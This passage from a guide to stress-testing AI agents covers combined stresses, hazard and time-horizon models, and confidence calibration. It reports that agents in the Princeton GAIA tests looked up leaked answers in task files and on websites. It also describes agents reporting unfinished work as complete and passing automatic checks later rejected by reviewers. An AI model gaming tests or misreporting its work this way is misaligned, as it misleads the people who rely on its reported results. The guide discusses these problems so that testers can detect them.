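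The firm should next find out where P's cliff is. *ROBOGATE* (2026) describes a two-stage method for robots. The first stage spreads its tests evenly over the conditions, and the second runs 10,000 more where the success rate was between 30 and 70 per cent. That rule can miss a sharp cliff, because if success fell from 93 to 20 per cent between neighbouring strengths, no result would fall in that range. It is safer to add tests wherever two neighbouring results differ widely. For P, the tester would try failure rates of 16, 17, 18 and 19 per cent. If success were 91 per cent at 17 and 64 per cent at 18, the firm would know that the approved limit left a margin of only about two percentage points.

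*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) uses a measure from pharmacology. It inserts increasing amounts of disruptive text into a model's input, fits an S-shaped curve to the results, and estimates the dose at which half the runs end differently. It treats this dose as a definite threshold only if the whole margin of error lies within the range tested. P would reach the equivalent point, where half its tasks fail, at about 21 per cent of look-ups. Q still succeeds on 57 per cent of tasks at the highest strength, so the tester could conclude only that its halfway point is above 25 per cent.

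### Combining stresses

An agent that handles each stress separately may still fail when two occur together, as the air traffic controllers found with storms and equipment failures. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, a robot program called π0.5 succeeded 70.0 per cent of the time under one stress and 92.5 per cent under another. If the two stresses had caused failures in separate runs and had not interacted, 62.5 per cent of runs would have succeeded under both, but only 12.5 per cent did. Four other programs each succeeded at least 69.6 per cent of the time under either stress alone, but only 9.2 to 12.9 per cent of the time under both.

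Sawada and Kasahara tracked how individual cases changed when stresses were combined. They tested six robot programs on 400 cases at each of three stress strengths, applying six stresses one at a time and then all together. For OpenVLA-OFT at the middle strength, 13.5 per cent of cases passed all six separate tests but failed the combined one, while another 13.75 per cent failed at least one separate test but passed the combined one. These two groups made up more than a quarter of the cases, but they almost cancelled out in the overall success rate.

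A firm that plans to send difficult cases to a clerk may pick the wrong ones if it tests each kind of stress separately. For a program called VLA-JEPA, three-quarters of the failures under combined stress at the mildest strength were in cases that had passed every separate test.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Four stresses at five strengths need 20 tests if each stress is applied separately, but 625 to cover every combination of all four. The tester can begin with pairs of stresses that have a common cause. For example, an overloaded database may reject some look-ups and cut others short. Sawada and Kasahara's design adds only one combined test to each set of separate ones. It detects that a combination is harmful, but further tests are needed to identify the stresses responsible.

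### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University presented the results of a broad set of stress tests at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using tasks from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 questions require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated airline customers. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the 26 that had passed a check.

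Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The group also reworded each task five ways, changed the formats of data and tools, and injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 0.2 per call. They also measured the models' stated confidence and rule-breaking.

For each task, they calculated outcome consistency from p, the share of runs that succeeded:

Outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

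If an agent succeeds on four runs out of five, its success rate p is 0.8 and its consistency, (2p − 1)², is 0.36. Three successes give 0.04. Five successes give 1, and so do five failures, because the measure is highest when every run has the same outcome, whether success or failure.

They measured robustness as a ratio:

Robustness = accuracy under stress ÷ accuracy without it, up to a maximum of 1

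An agent whose accuracy falls from 80 per cent to 68 per cent when users reword their requests has a robustness of 68 ÷ 80 = 0.85.

Most of the models tolerated the tool faults. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists 12 of the 15 models with a fault robustness of at least 0.95. Scores for rewording varied more, from 0.76 to 0.96, and only two models reached 0.95. Rewording did more harm on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading often does no damage. A misread question on GAIA can lead an agent to run a completely different web search.

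Consistency improved less than accuracy. Newer models solved noticeably more tasks but still often failed on tasks they had solved on another run. They were also more likely to repeat the same kinds of action than to do them in the same order. The least accurate model, with 16.7 per cent accuracy, had an outcome consistency of 0.80, while a model with 74.6 per cent accuracy had 0.83.

Part of that gap comes from the formula. An agent that always fails a task scores 1 for consistency, while a better version that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Few users would call the better version less reliable. Consistency is easiest to interpret next to accuracy, since a high score on both means the agent usually gets the same tasks right every time.

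### A corrected formula and leaked answers

The first version of the consistency measure contained a mistake. It divided the variance between runs by the largest variance possible at that success rate, then subtracted the result from 1. But it used the sample variance, which is too high by a factor of 5/4 when there are five runs. Any task with mixed results therefore scored 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the software replaced with zero. As a result, an agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded three times. After four readers pointed out the mistake, the group published the corrected formula and recalculated the results, which still supported the general finding that reliability was improving slowly.

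The group also found three ways agents could get GAIA's answers. Each question was stored in the same file as its correct answer, in a folder that agents could open. Agents could tell from the names of other folders which test they were taking. Some agents also went directly to websites that hosted copies of the answers. The group removed the answers from the files, hid the name of the test and blocked the common websites that hosted copies.

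Such leaks are especially misleading in a stress test. An agent that looks up an answer will probably find it however the question is worded, so cheating can raise its robustness as well as its accuracy. Faults in the test software can also distort results. Agents failed every GAIA task that used an Excel spreadsheet because a piece of software was missing. Those failures lowered their accuracy but raised their consistency, since an agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score.

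### One strength gives one point

Rabanser and colleagues defined four styles of rewording and three strengths of format change, but reported results for one of each and for a single fault rate. The results therefore compare normal conditions with one stressed condition, and do not show how performance falls between or beyond them.

Testing at a single strength can be misleading, because the choice of strength can decide which agent looks more robust. With the first strength as the baseline, P would have a robustness of 0.98 and Q 0.82 at the third strength, but P would have 0.63 and Q 0.74 at the fourth. Gupta's experiments come a little closer to a curve, with three strengths of rewording, but they used only two fault rates, one of which was zero.

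The Princeton test was also milder than its 20 per cent fault rate suggests, because the test software retried each faulty call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 per cent chance of success. A call therefore had about a 2 per cent chance of failing permanently (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). An agent making ten calls had a 19 per cent chance of at least one permanent failure, compared with 89 per cent without the retries. About nine in ten of the faults also produced an explicit error, the kind that agents handle best.

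Iannillo and colleagues used harsher faults and got a very different result. They tested two open models of different sizes on 25 tasks, using a mix of faults drawn from their incident reports, most of them permanent. The average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one. Retrying cannot fix a permanent fault. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* is consistent with this, since a missing tool was the only fault in its experiments that clearly lowered recovery.

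The two results are compatible because agents can cope well with brief, obvious faults and badly with lasting ones, so a tester should vary how long a fault lasts as well as how often it occurs. The difference also shows how much the software around a model affects the outcome. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviewing preprints, notes that firms improve reliability mainly through choices such as the number of retries, which the Princeton study did not vary. The firm should therefore test the complete agent it plans to use, including its retry rules.

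### How a stress test can mislead

Averaging over tasks can hide a sudden drop in performance on one of them. Suppose the firm handles ten kinds of invoice, and a change of date format lowers success on one kind from 95 per cent to 5 per cent while the other nine stay at 95. The overall rate falls to 86 per cent, which looks like a mild loss. If performance on different tasks drops suddenly at different levels of stress, the average can also show a gradual decline, as it can when results are averaged over copies of a damaged network. The tester should plot a separate curve for each kind of task and look closely at the kinds that matter most to the firm.

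In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, several robot programs scored 12.5 per cent under combined stresses on the benchmark's eight test tasks. That score could mean that a program always succeeded at one task and always failed at the other seven, or that it succeeded an eighth of the time at every task. Only the first kind of program could still do useful work, and only on its one task.

A test also covers only the stresses on its list. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that theirs left out common changes such as a reorganised database or a new version of a tool. More tests of the same kind would not fill such a gap. In CrowdStrike's case, 12 tests missed the fault. A tester can reduce the risk by asking the clerks who do the job now what goes wrong, and by adding a test after each new kind of incident, but some surprises will remain.

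Developers can improve an agent's score without making it much safer, for example by training it on the test itself. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created a widely used test for image classifiers with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and noise, each at five strengths. They advised developers not to train on these kinds of damage because, in earlier experiments, a network trained on one type of blur did not necessarily cope with another. A firm can protect its own test by keeping some of the stresses secret from the supplier.

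Hendrycks and Dietterich's main score adds up a classifier's errors over all five strengths of damage, so it would rate P and Q as equal. It can also improve simply because a classifier makes fewer errors on undamaged images, so they added a second score that counts only the extra errors that damage causes. Between AlexNet and the later ResNet classifiers, the main score improved considerably, but the second did not.

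Measuring only the relative loss has the opposite weakness, because it favours agents that perform badly from the start. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, Kimi-K3's score on the professional tasks fell by 2.5 per cent, from 40.0 to 39.0. GPT-5.6-Sol's fell by 5.7 per cent, from 85.5 to 80.6, but was still about twice Kimi-K3's. In the Princeton results, the model with 16.7 per cent accuracy had a perfect score for fault robustness. Like the brittleness ratio, this score can improve when normal performance gets worse, so a firm should ask for the success rate at every level of stress as well as any summary score.

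## Testing how performance falls over long tasks

The length of a task is itself a stress, because each extra step is another chance for the agent to make a mistake. Suppose the firm wants its agent to close the monthly accounts, a job of about 100 steps in which each step relies on earlier ones. If the agent enters a wrong exchange rate at step 12, every later total that uses the rate will be wrong. Paying 100 separate invoices is not a long task in this sense, because one bad payment doesn't affect the other 99.

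### The constant-hazard model

The simplest model assumes that the agent has the same chance, r, of doing each step correctly, and that one wrong step spoils the whole task. Here r is the per-step reliability, and the chance of completing a task of H steps is:

Success = rᴴ

When r is 0.99, the agent completes 90 per cent of 10-step tasks but only 37 per cent of 100-step tasks. Its hazard, the chance that the next step goes wrong when all the earlier ones went right, stays at 1 per cent throughout.

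Such an agent has a half-life of 69 steps. Its success rate is 50 per cent on a task of that length and 25 per cent on one of 138 steps, since doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. High reliability over a long task therefore requires a very low error rate per step. To close the accounts correctly 99 months out of 100, the agent could make only one error in every 10,000 steps.

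Real agents may behave differently. The hazard may rise during a task, perhaps because the agent's record of its work fills up with old material. The agent may notice and repair some of its errors. Or it may work almost perfectly until it reaches a limit, such as the amount of text it can process at once, and then fail.

| | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard of 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
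| Hazard of 0.5% for 50 steps, then 1.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| Errors on 1% of steps, of which the agent repairs 80% | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| No errors before step 60, then certain failure | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A tester who stopped at 50 steps would misjudge two of these agents. Squaring the second agent's 78 per cent gives a forecast of 61 per cent for 100 steps, far above the actual 37 per cent, and the fourth agent would look perfect. The tester has to run tasks as long as the ones the firm plans to hand over, and preferably some longer ones.

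### How mixed tasks mislead

The shape of the curve may also come from the tasks instead of the agent. Imagine that half the firm's tasks are so easy for the agent that r is 1, and that r is 0.9 on the other half. The average r is 0.95, but a forecast based on that average goes badly wrong:

| | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the average r of 0.95 | 60% | 8% |
| Actual success over both kinds of task | 67% | 50% |

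By step 50 the agent has failed on nearly all the hard tasks and none of the easy ones. Over the whole set, the hazard appears to fall from 5 per cent at the first step to 2.6 per cent at the eleventh and less than 0.1 per cent at the fifty-first. The agent's reliability on each kind of task never changes, but someone who saw only the pooled results might conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works. Separate curves would show the firm that it could hand over easy tasks of any length and should keep the hard ones.

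### Nine models on a hidden chain

Shubhra Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested the constant-hazard model on nine mostly small or older language models, using 10,664 recorded runs. There were four kinds of task. The first three were keeping account balances, tracking a variable and editing a string of text. In the fourth, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each node to find the next one, so it could not plan the route in advance.

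Mittal compared three shapes of decline for each combination of model and task. The constant-hazard curve fitted best in 28 of 36 cases, and most of the exceptions were cliffs. The hidden chain produced some of the sharpest falls:

| Share of runs that succeeded | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
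| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

Under a constant hazard, Qwen2.5-72B's success rate of 87 per cent at 8 steps would imply about 76 per cent at 16, but the measured rate was 13 per cent. The rates are all close to multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 runs. Even with so few runs, the 95 per cent intervals for the 8-step and 16-step rates, roughly 62 to 96 per cent and 4 to 38 per cent, do not overlap. Qwen2.5-7B's rise from 7 to 33 per cent does not fit a constant hazard either, though it could partly be chance.

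Mittal also argues that the hazard rises within a run, because the share of steps done correctly fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. But an agent with a constant hazard could produce the same pattern if it never recovered from errors, since one wrong balance would make later balances wrong too. A tester can measure the hazard by finding, at each step, the share of still-correct runs that make their first error.

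Mittal's forecasts for well-known benchmarks are weaker evidence than the measured success rates. They start from an average per-step reliability of 0.61 and give a success rate of 0.42 for 8-step tasks and 0.24 for 100-step ones. But 0.61 to the eighth power is about 0.02, so the stated average does not produce these numbers. Averaging many separate curves might produce similar ones, for the same reason that the mixed tasks above beat their forecast.

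Those rates describe models that much stronger ones have since replaced. They are useful as evidence that a model can score perfectly at 4 steps and fail almost completely at 16, but much less useful for estimating what a leading model can do now.

### Partial credit

A pass-or-fail score treats an agent that completes nine-tenths of a long task the same as one that fails at the start. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, give partial credit. They divided each of 396 tasks into three to six subtasks, with weights that add up to 1:

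Graceful Degradation Score = total weight of the subtasks completed correctly

The study tested ten open models on tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided into four groups by how long they would take a person, from under 5 minutes to over two hours. With three attempts per task and two versions of the software around the model, this came to 23,392 runs. In the standard version, the average score for software tasks fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest, while the score for document tasks fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

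The difference arises partly because the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many steps the agent needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. A firm that plots success against human hours could therefore see it fall slowly for one kind of work and quickly for another, even if the agent were equally reliable per call in both.

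Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than a constant hazard would predict, and cite two models. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8 per cent of the shortest tasks. If tasks in the third group have four times as many steps, a constant hazard would give it a success rate of 33 per cent on them (0.758⁴), but its actual rate was 22.2 per cent. By the same calculation, however, eight of the ten models did better than predicted. DeepSeek V3, for example, should have fallen from 92.9 to 74 per cent but fell only to 84.8. The factor of four is a rough guess, so these results do not establish that the hazard rises.

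They also found evidence that longer tasks can be harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even one subtask in 1 per cent of its runs in the shortest group of tasks and 25 per cent in the longest. Errors that build up slowly over a long task would not normally cause this increase.

### When half a task is worse than none

The Graceful Degradation Score measures an agent's progress on a task, not how gracefully it fails. One of the software tasks is to fix a slow database query. Finding the cause earns 0.25, a working fix 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. An agent that speeds up the query but corrupts the data and fails the tests scores 0.60. An agent that finds the cause, changes nothing and asks for help scores at most 0.45, though most database owners would much prefer that outcome.

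The order of the steps matters too. If an agent pays a supplier and then stops before marking the invoice as paid, the next run may pay the supplier again. For much the same reason, Zhou and colleagues did not let a damaged data store return half an update.

Partial credit is fair when the finished parts are useful by themselves, as with a report that covers four of five competitors. For the monthly accounts, the tester could instead mark the points at which the agent can stop without leaving the books inconsistent, and give credit only for reaching one of them. The tester could also record how each failed run left the accounts and whether the agent reported what it had not done, since an unfinished job is much easier to repair when the agent says accurately what is missing than when it describes the job as complete.

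### Detecting a meltdown

Some failing agents stop making sensible progress altogether. They repeat the same calls, contradict what they found earlier or invent a tool's output. Khanal and colleagues call this a meltdown and try to detect when it begins from the variety of tools an agent uses. For the last five calls, they calculate the entropy, where p is the share of calls that went to each tool:

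Entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Five calls to one tool have an entropy of 0 bits, and one call to each of five tools gives 2.32 bits. The Meltdown Onset Point is the first step at which entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and has risen by more than a set amount over the previous five steps. Khanal and colleagues tuned both thresholds on shorter tasks and arrived at zero for the required rise, so any increase meets the second condition.

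With five calls, entropy exceeds 1.711 bits only if the agent has used at least four different tools. The agents had seven tools, and a competent programmer might well use four in quick succession to list a folder, read a file, edit it and run a test. An agent that calls one tool over and over has an entropy of zero, so the measure misses one of the main symptoms it is meant to detect. A separate check in the test software did stop runs that repeated an identical call three times within six steps.

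The study's most surprising result is that the two models flagged most often on the longest tasks also had the best Graceful Degradation Scores. The measure flagged 19 per cent of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13 per cent of MiniMax M2.5's, and the models scored 0.87 and 0.89 respectively. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral out of control. The measure may also have flagged these runs because good work on a long task requires a variety of tools. A firm could test this by checking whether flagged runs of its own agent fail more often than unflagged runs of the same tasks.

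### Shorter histories and extra notes

Shortening an agent's history can make its performance fall faster over long tasks. Mittal gave models the same operations with either the full history or a shortened one, to test whether long tasks fail because the agent has too much text to process. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36 per cent with the full history and about 50 per cent with the shortened one. Trimming had removed some of the models' own earlier work, which they apparently still needed.

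Letting agents keep notes did not help either. In the second version of their software, Khanal and colleagues gave each agent a notepad that it saw at every step. None of the ten models scored better on tasks of more than half an hour, and Kimi K2.5 fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Writing and rereading the notes used up steps and space. These designs were simple and a better one might work, but a firm should not assume that adding memory makes a long task safer. It can check by running the same tasks with and without memory.

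### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time, and defines the 80 per cent horizon in the same way. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, not to how long the agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

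The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each agent's results and reads both horizons from it. According to the first study, the 50 per cent horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months, and growth later sped up.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed that these results could be explained by a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of the task, measured by the time a human would take. The 50 per cent horizon is then the agent's half-life, and the 80 per cent horizon should be 0.32 times as long (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5). Ord showed that this model fitted the early data about as well as METR's curve, with one fewer parameter to estimate.

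Later models fit the prediction less well. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes its summary of the best public models in February and March 2026:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon under a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Best public models, early 2026 | about 12 h | about 1.5 h | 3.9 h |

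All three measured 80 per cent horizons are shorter than predicted. The gap seems to widen down the table, but the estimates in the last row are uncertain, ranging from 5 to 61 hours for the 50 per cent horizon and from 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes for the 80 per cent horizon. METR thinks the two horizons are growing at similar rates.

The 80 per cent horizon is more useful than the 50 per cent one for deciding about autonomy, though even it may not be strict enough. A firm that let an agent work alone on 12-hour tasks because its 50 per cent horizon was 12 hours should expect it to fail on half of them.

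### Ord's revision

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton (2026), who fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how long machine parts last:

Success = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

Here t is the length of the task, λ sets the timescale, and k shows how the hazard changes. If k is 1, the hazard is constant. Below 1 it falls as the task goes on, and above 1 it rises. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model. Ord puts most agents at about 0.6 and the people who did METR's tasks at about 0.37. The effect is easiest to see for three workers who all have a 50 per cent horizon of one hour:

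| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A falling hazard makes the decline gentler beyond the horizon but also means more failures on short tasks. A firm that wants an agent to do short tasks almost perfectly would prefer the first column, even though its curve is the steepest.

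As Ord pointed out in 2025, a set of tasks with different hazards produces a falling hazard overall even if the hazard on each task is constant, which is what happened with the mixed tasks above. METR's tasks are also mixed. On those that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave varying results on the rest. So k below 1 may reflect METR's tasks as much as the models, and it doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work.

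Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another reason to doubt a constant hazard per human minute. Across 26 models and 228 tasks, difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Under a constant hazard, an agent with 98 per cent success at 2 minutes would instead drop to 74 per cent at 30. Because difficulty is nearly flat up to 30 minutes, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

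### How far to trust the horizons

The choice of curve matters most at the high success rates that unattended work requires. A METR-style curve that passes through 50 per cent at 12 hours and 80 per cent at 1.5 hours reaches 99 per cent for tasks of about 44 seconds. With a constant hazard and the same 12-hour half-life, success reaches 99 per cent for tasks of about 10 minutes. By Ord's account, Hamilton's Weibull fits put the 99 per cent horizon at a twentieth of the METR curve's figure, and the data are not sufficient to tell which is right. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

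Occasional failures on easy tasks can raise a model's 50 per cent horizon and lower its 80 per cent horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a trial in which the analyst changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks of under 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. Its 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Someone who wants to know how an agent fails would learn more from the list of easy tasks it got wrong than from either horizon.

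There are also few long tasks to test systems on. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) take people eight hours or more. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and does not take the central figure of 12 hours literally. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Estimates of the growth rate are more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler varied the estimates of how long tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, while a systematic error in those estimates could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

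Some apparent successes on long tasks are actually failures. Metavert reports METR's finding that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the runs that had passed automatic scoring. These are the worst kind of unsignalled failure for an unattended agent, because the check that should have caught them passed them.

METR added far longer tasks to its tests in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities that a computer can score are still growing exponentially, but that models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America summarises the results in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

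Everyday work may resemble the second kind of task more than the first. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80 per cent success, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios mean little, because the comparison involves different tasks and an extrapolation that METR did not make. But the comparison is still a strong reason for the firm to test its agent on its own accounts before relying on a horizon from software tests.

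### Whether agents correct their own errors

An agent can make many mistakes and still finish a long task if it repairs them. Leading models must be able to do this to some extent, because METR's typical long task is to debug a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem, and an agent that could not respond to a failed attempt would rarely finish. If such a task takes 500 tool calls and the agent succeeds half the time, no more than about 0.14 per cent of its calls can introduce an error that it never repairs.

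People may still sustain their performance over long tasks better than models do. In METR's data, human success falls unusually slowly as tasks get longer. People succeeded on about half of tasks at 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would reduce that to 0.4 per cent at 12 hours, but they still succeeded on more than 20 per cent. (Ord's paper predicts 6.25 per cent because it halves the success rate each time the length doubles, instead of squaring it.) Hamilton finds that GPT-5 and Claude Opus now have about the same λ as people but a higher k, which he interprets as a sign that people correct more of their errors. Ord mentions that the slow fall could also come from combining people of different ability, since the weaker ones fail early and the stronger ones remain.

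Mistakes are also easier to notice in software, because a program that does not work often produces an error message. A wrong exchange rate in the accounts produces no such message, so an agent that recovers well from failed tests might still use the wrong rate through to the end.

The firm can test for this by planting errors. It could pause 100 runs at step 30, copy each one, and change a single exchange rate in the copy. If 90 of the untouched runs and 60 of the altered copies end with correct accounts, the agent repaired about two-thirds of the planted errors. Its own errors may be harder to find, since whatever led it to make a mistake may also lead it to overlook the mistake later.

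### Splitting a long task

Khanal and colleagues recommend dividing a long task into short ones and restarting the agent at each boundary. Dividing the task does not help by itself. If the agent's success rate per step, r, is 0.99, it completes a 10-step part 90 per cent of the time, and its chance of completing ten such parts in a row is still 37 per cent.

The gain comes from checking each part before the next begins. If a check catches every failed part and the agent gets one more try at it, the chance of completing all 100 steps rises to 91 per cent. If the check catches only half of the failures, the chance is 58 per cent. For the monthly accounts, a check might compare the bank balance with the ledger after every ten steps, which takes little work and does not rely on the agent to notice its own errors. The firm must also undo the first try before the second, so the agent should keep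 its entries in draft and send no payments until the part has passed.

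## Testing whether the system signals its own errors

A firm can contain an error only if something alerts it in time. So before the firm stops checking every task, it needs to know how many of the errors would turn up in the few it still checks.

To find out, a tester records the agent's confidence on each task in a trial and compares it with the results.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

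To measure calibration, the tester groups tasks with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its tasks that the agent got right. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

Calibration error = Σ (tasks in group ÷ all tasks) × |share right − average confidence|

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Its meaning is simpler than its name. Pick at random one task that the agent got right and one that it got wrong. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half:

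AUROC = P(right task has higher confidence) + ½ × P(both have the same confidence)

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. Below 0.5, the agent tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared gap between the confidence and the result, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better:

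Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

Suppose two systems each do 100 tasks and get 80 right:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 80% on every task | 95% on 80 tasks, 20% on the other 20 |
| Tasks right | 80 of 100 | 76 of the 80, and 4 of the 20 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Errors found by reviewing the 20 least confident tasks | 4 on average | 16 |

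System A, like the invoice system that assigned 98 per cent confidence to every payment, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't show a reviewer which outputs to check.

B's AUROC compares each of the 80 right tasks with each of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs. The right task has the higher confidence in 76 × 16 = 1,216 pairs, and the two tie in 76 × 4 + 4 × 16 = 368. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (1,216 + 184) ÷ 1,600 = 0.875. B's Brier score is (76 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.95² + 4 × 0.8² + 16 × 0.2²) ÷ 100 = 0.07.

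Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. If B had stated 70 and 60 per cent instead of 95 and 20, its AUROC would be the same, and the tester could replace each figure with the success rate measured in the trial. No such correction would help with A. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, forecast its own success at simulated household tasks, and then adjusted the forecasts to match the results. The calibration error fell from 0.65 to almost zero, but only because the adjusted forecast was about 11 per cent at every point, so, like System A's, it did not distinguish likely successes from likely failures.

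### Choosing which cases to hand over

In selective prediction, a system handles a case only if its confidence reaches a threshold. Below that it abstains, and a person takes the case. Two numbers describe the result:

Coverage = cases handled ÷ all cases

Risk = errors among the cases handled ÷ cases handled

At a threshold of 50 per cent, System B has 80 per cent coverage and 5 per cent risk. System A handles everything at any threshold up to 80 per cent and nothing above that. For a system with more varied confidence, the tester can try many thresholds and plot risk against coverage. If the confidence is informative, risk is low when the system handles only its highest-confidence cases and rises as it takes on lower-confidence ones.

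A system can reduce its risk by abstaining more, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends comparing methods at the same coverage. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) does this for a small model, Qwen-7B, on science questions. One method took confidence from the probabilities of the words in the answer, and the other asked the model to verify its answer. At 80 per cent coverage, the risk was 36.9 per cent with word probabilities and 27.1 per cent with verification. With risk limited to 10 per cent, the model could handle 46.3 per cent of the questions with verification and 0.9 per cent with word probabilities. On a second set of questions, verification reduced the risk at 80 per cent coverage by much less, from 44.4 to 39.5 per cent. Estimating risk at low coverage requires many test cases, and *Explicit Abstention Knobs for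 Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting risk when the system has accepted fewer than 50.

A firm can also set the threshold from its costs. If a review costs $10 and an error costs $500, reviewing a task is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 2 per cent. Even the tasks to which System B assigns 95 per cent confidence would need review. If an error cost only $100, the break-even point would be 10 per cent, and the firm could skip reviewing those 80 tasks. This calculation requires good calibration because it uses the percentages themselves, whereas picking the 20 least confident tasks requires only good discrimination.

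A system can detect its errors without being able to correct them. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) tested software that reworded each question, checked whether a small model gave the same answer, and replaced answers the model did not repeat. The check had an AUROC of 0.99. Yet the software succeeded and failed on the same tasks as the model did when it answered once, while making more than four times as many calls to the model. Retrying improves accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils, so a firm that wants its agent to retry doubtful tasks should count both.

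### Conformal prediction

A threshold that worked in a trial may not work as well on new cases. Conformal prediction offers a guarantee by giving a set of possible answers instead of one. Suppose an agent assigns invoices to accounts and gives each possible account a percentage. The firm wants the set to contain the right account at least 90 per cent of the time:

1. Take 99 past invoices for which a clerk has confirmed the right account.
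2. Score each one as 1 minus the confidence that the agent gave the right account.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the 90th, say 0.85.
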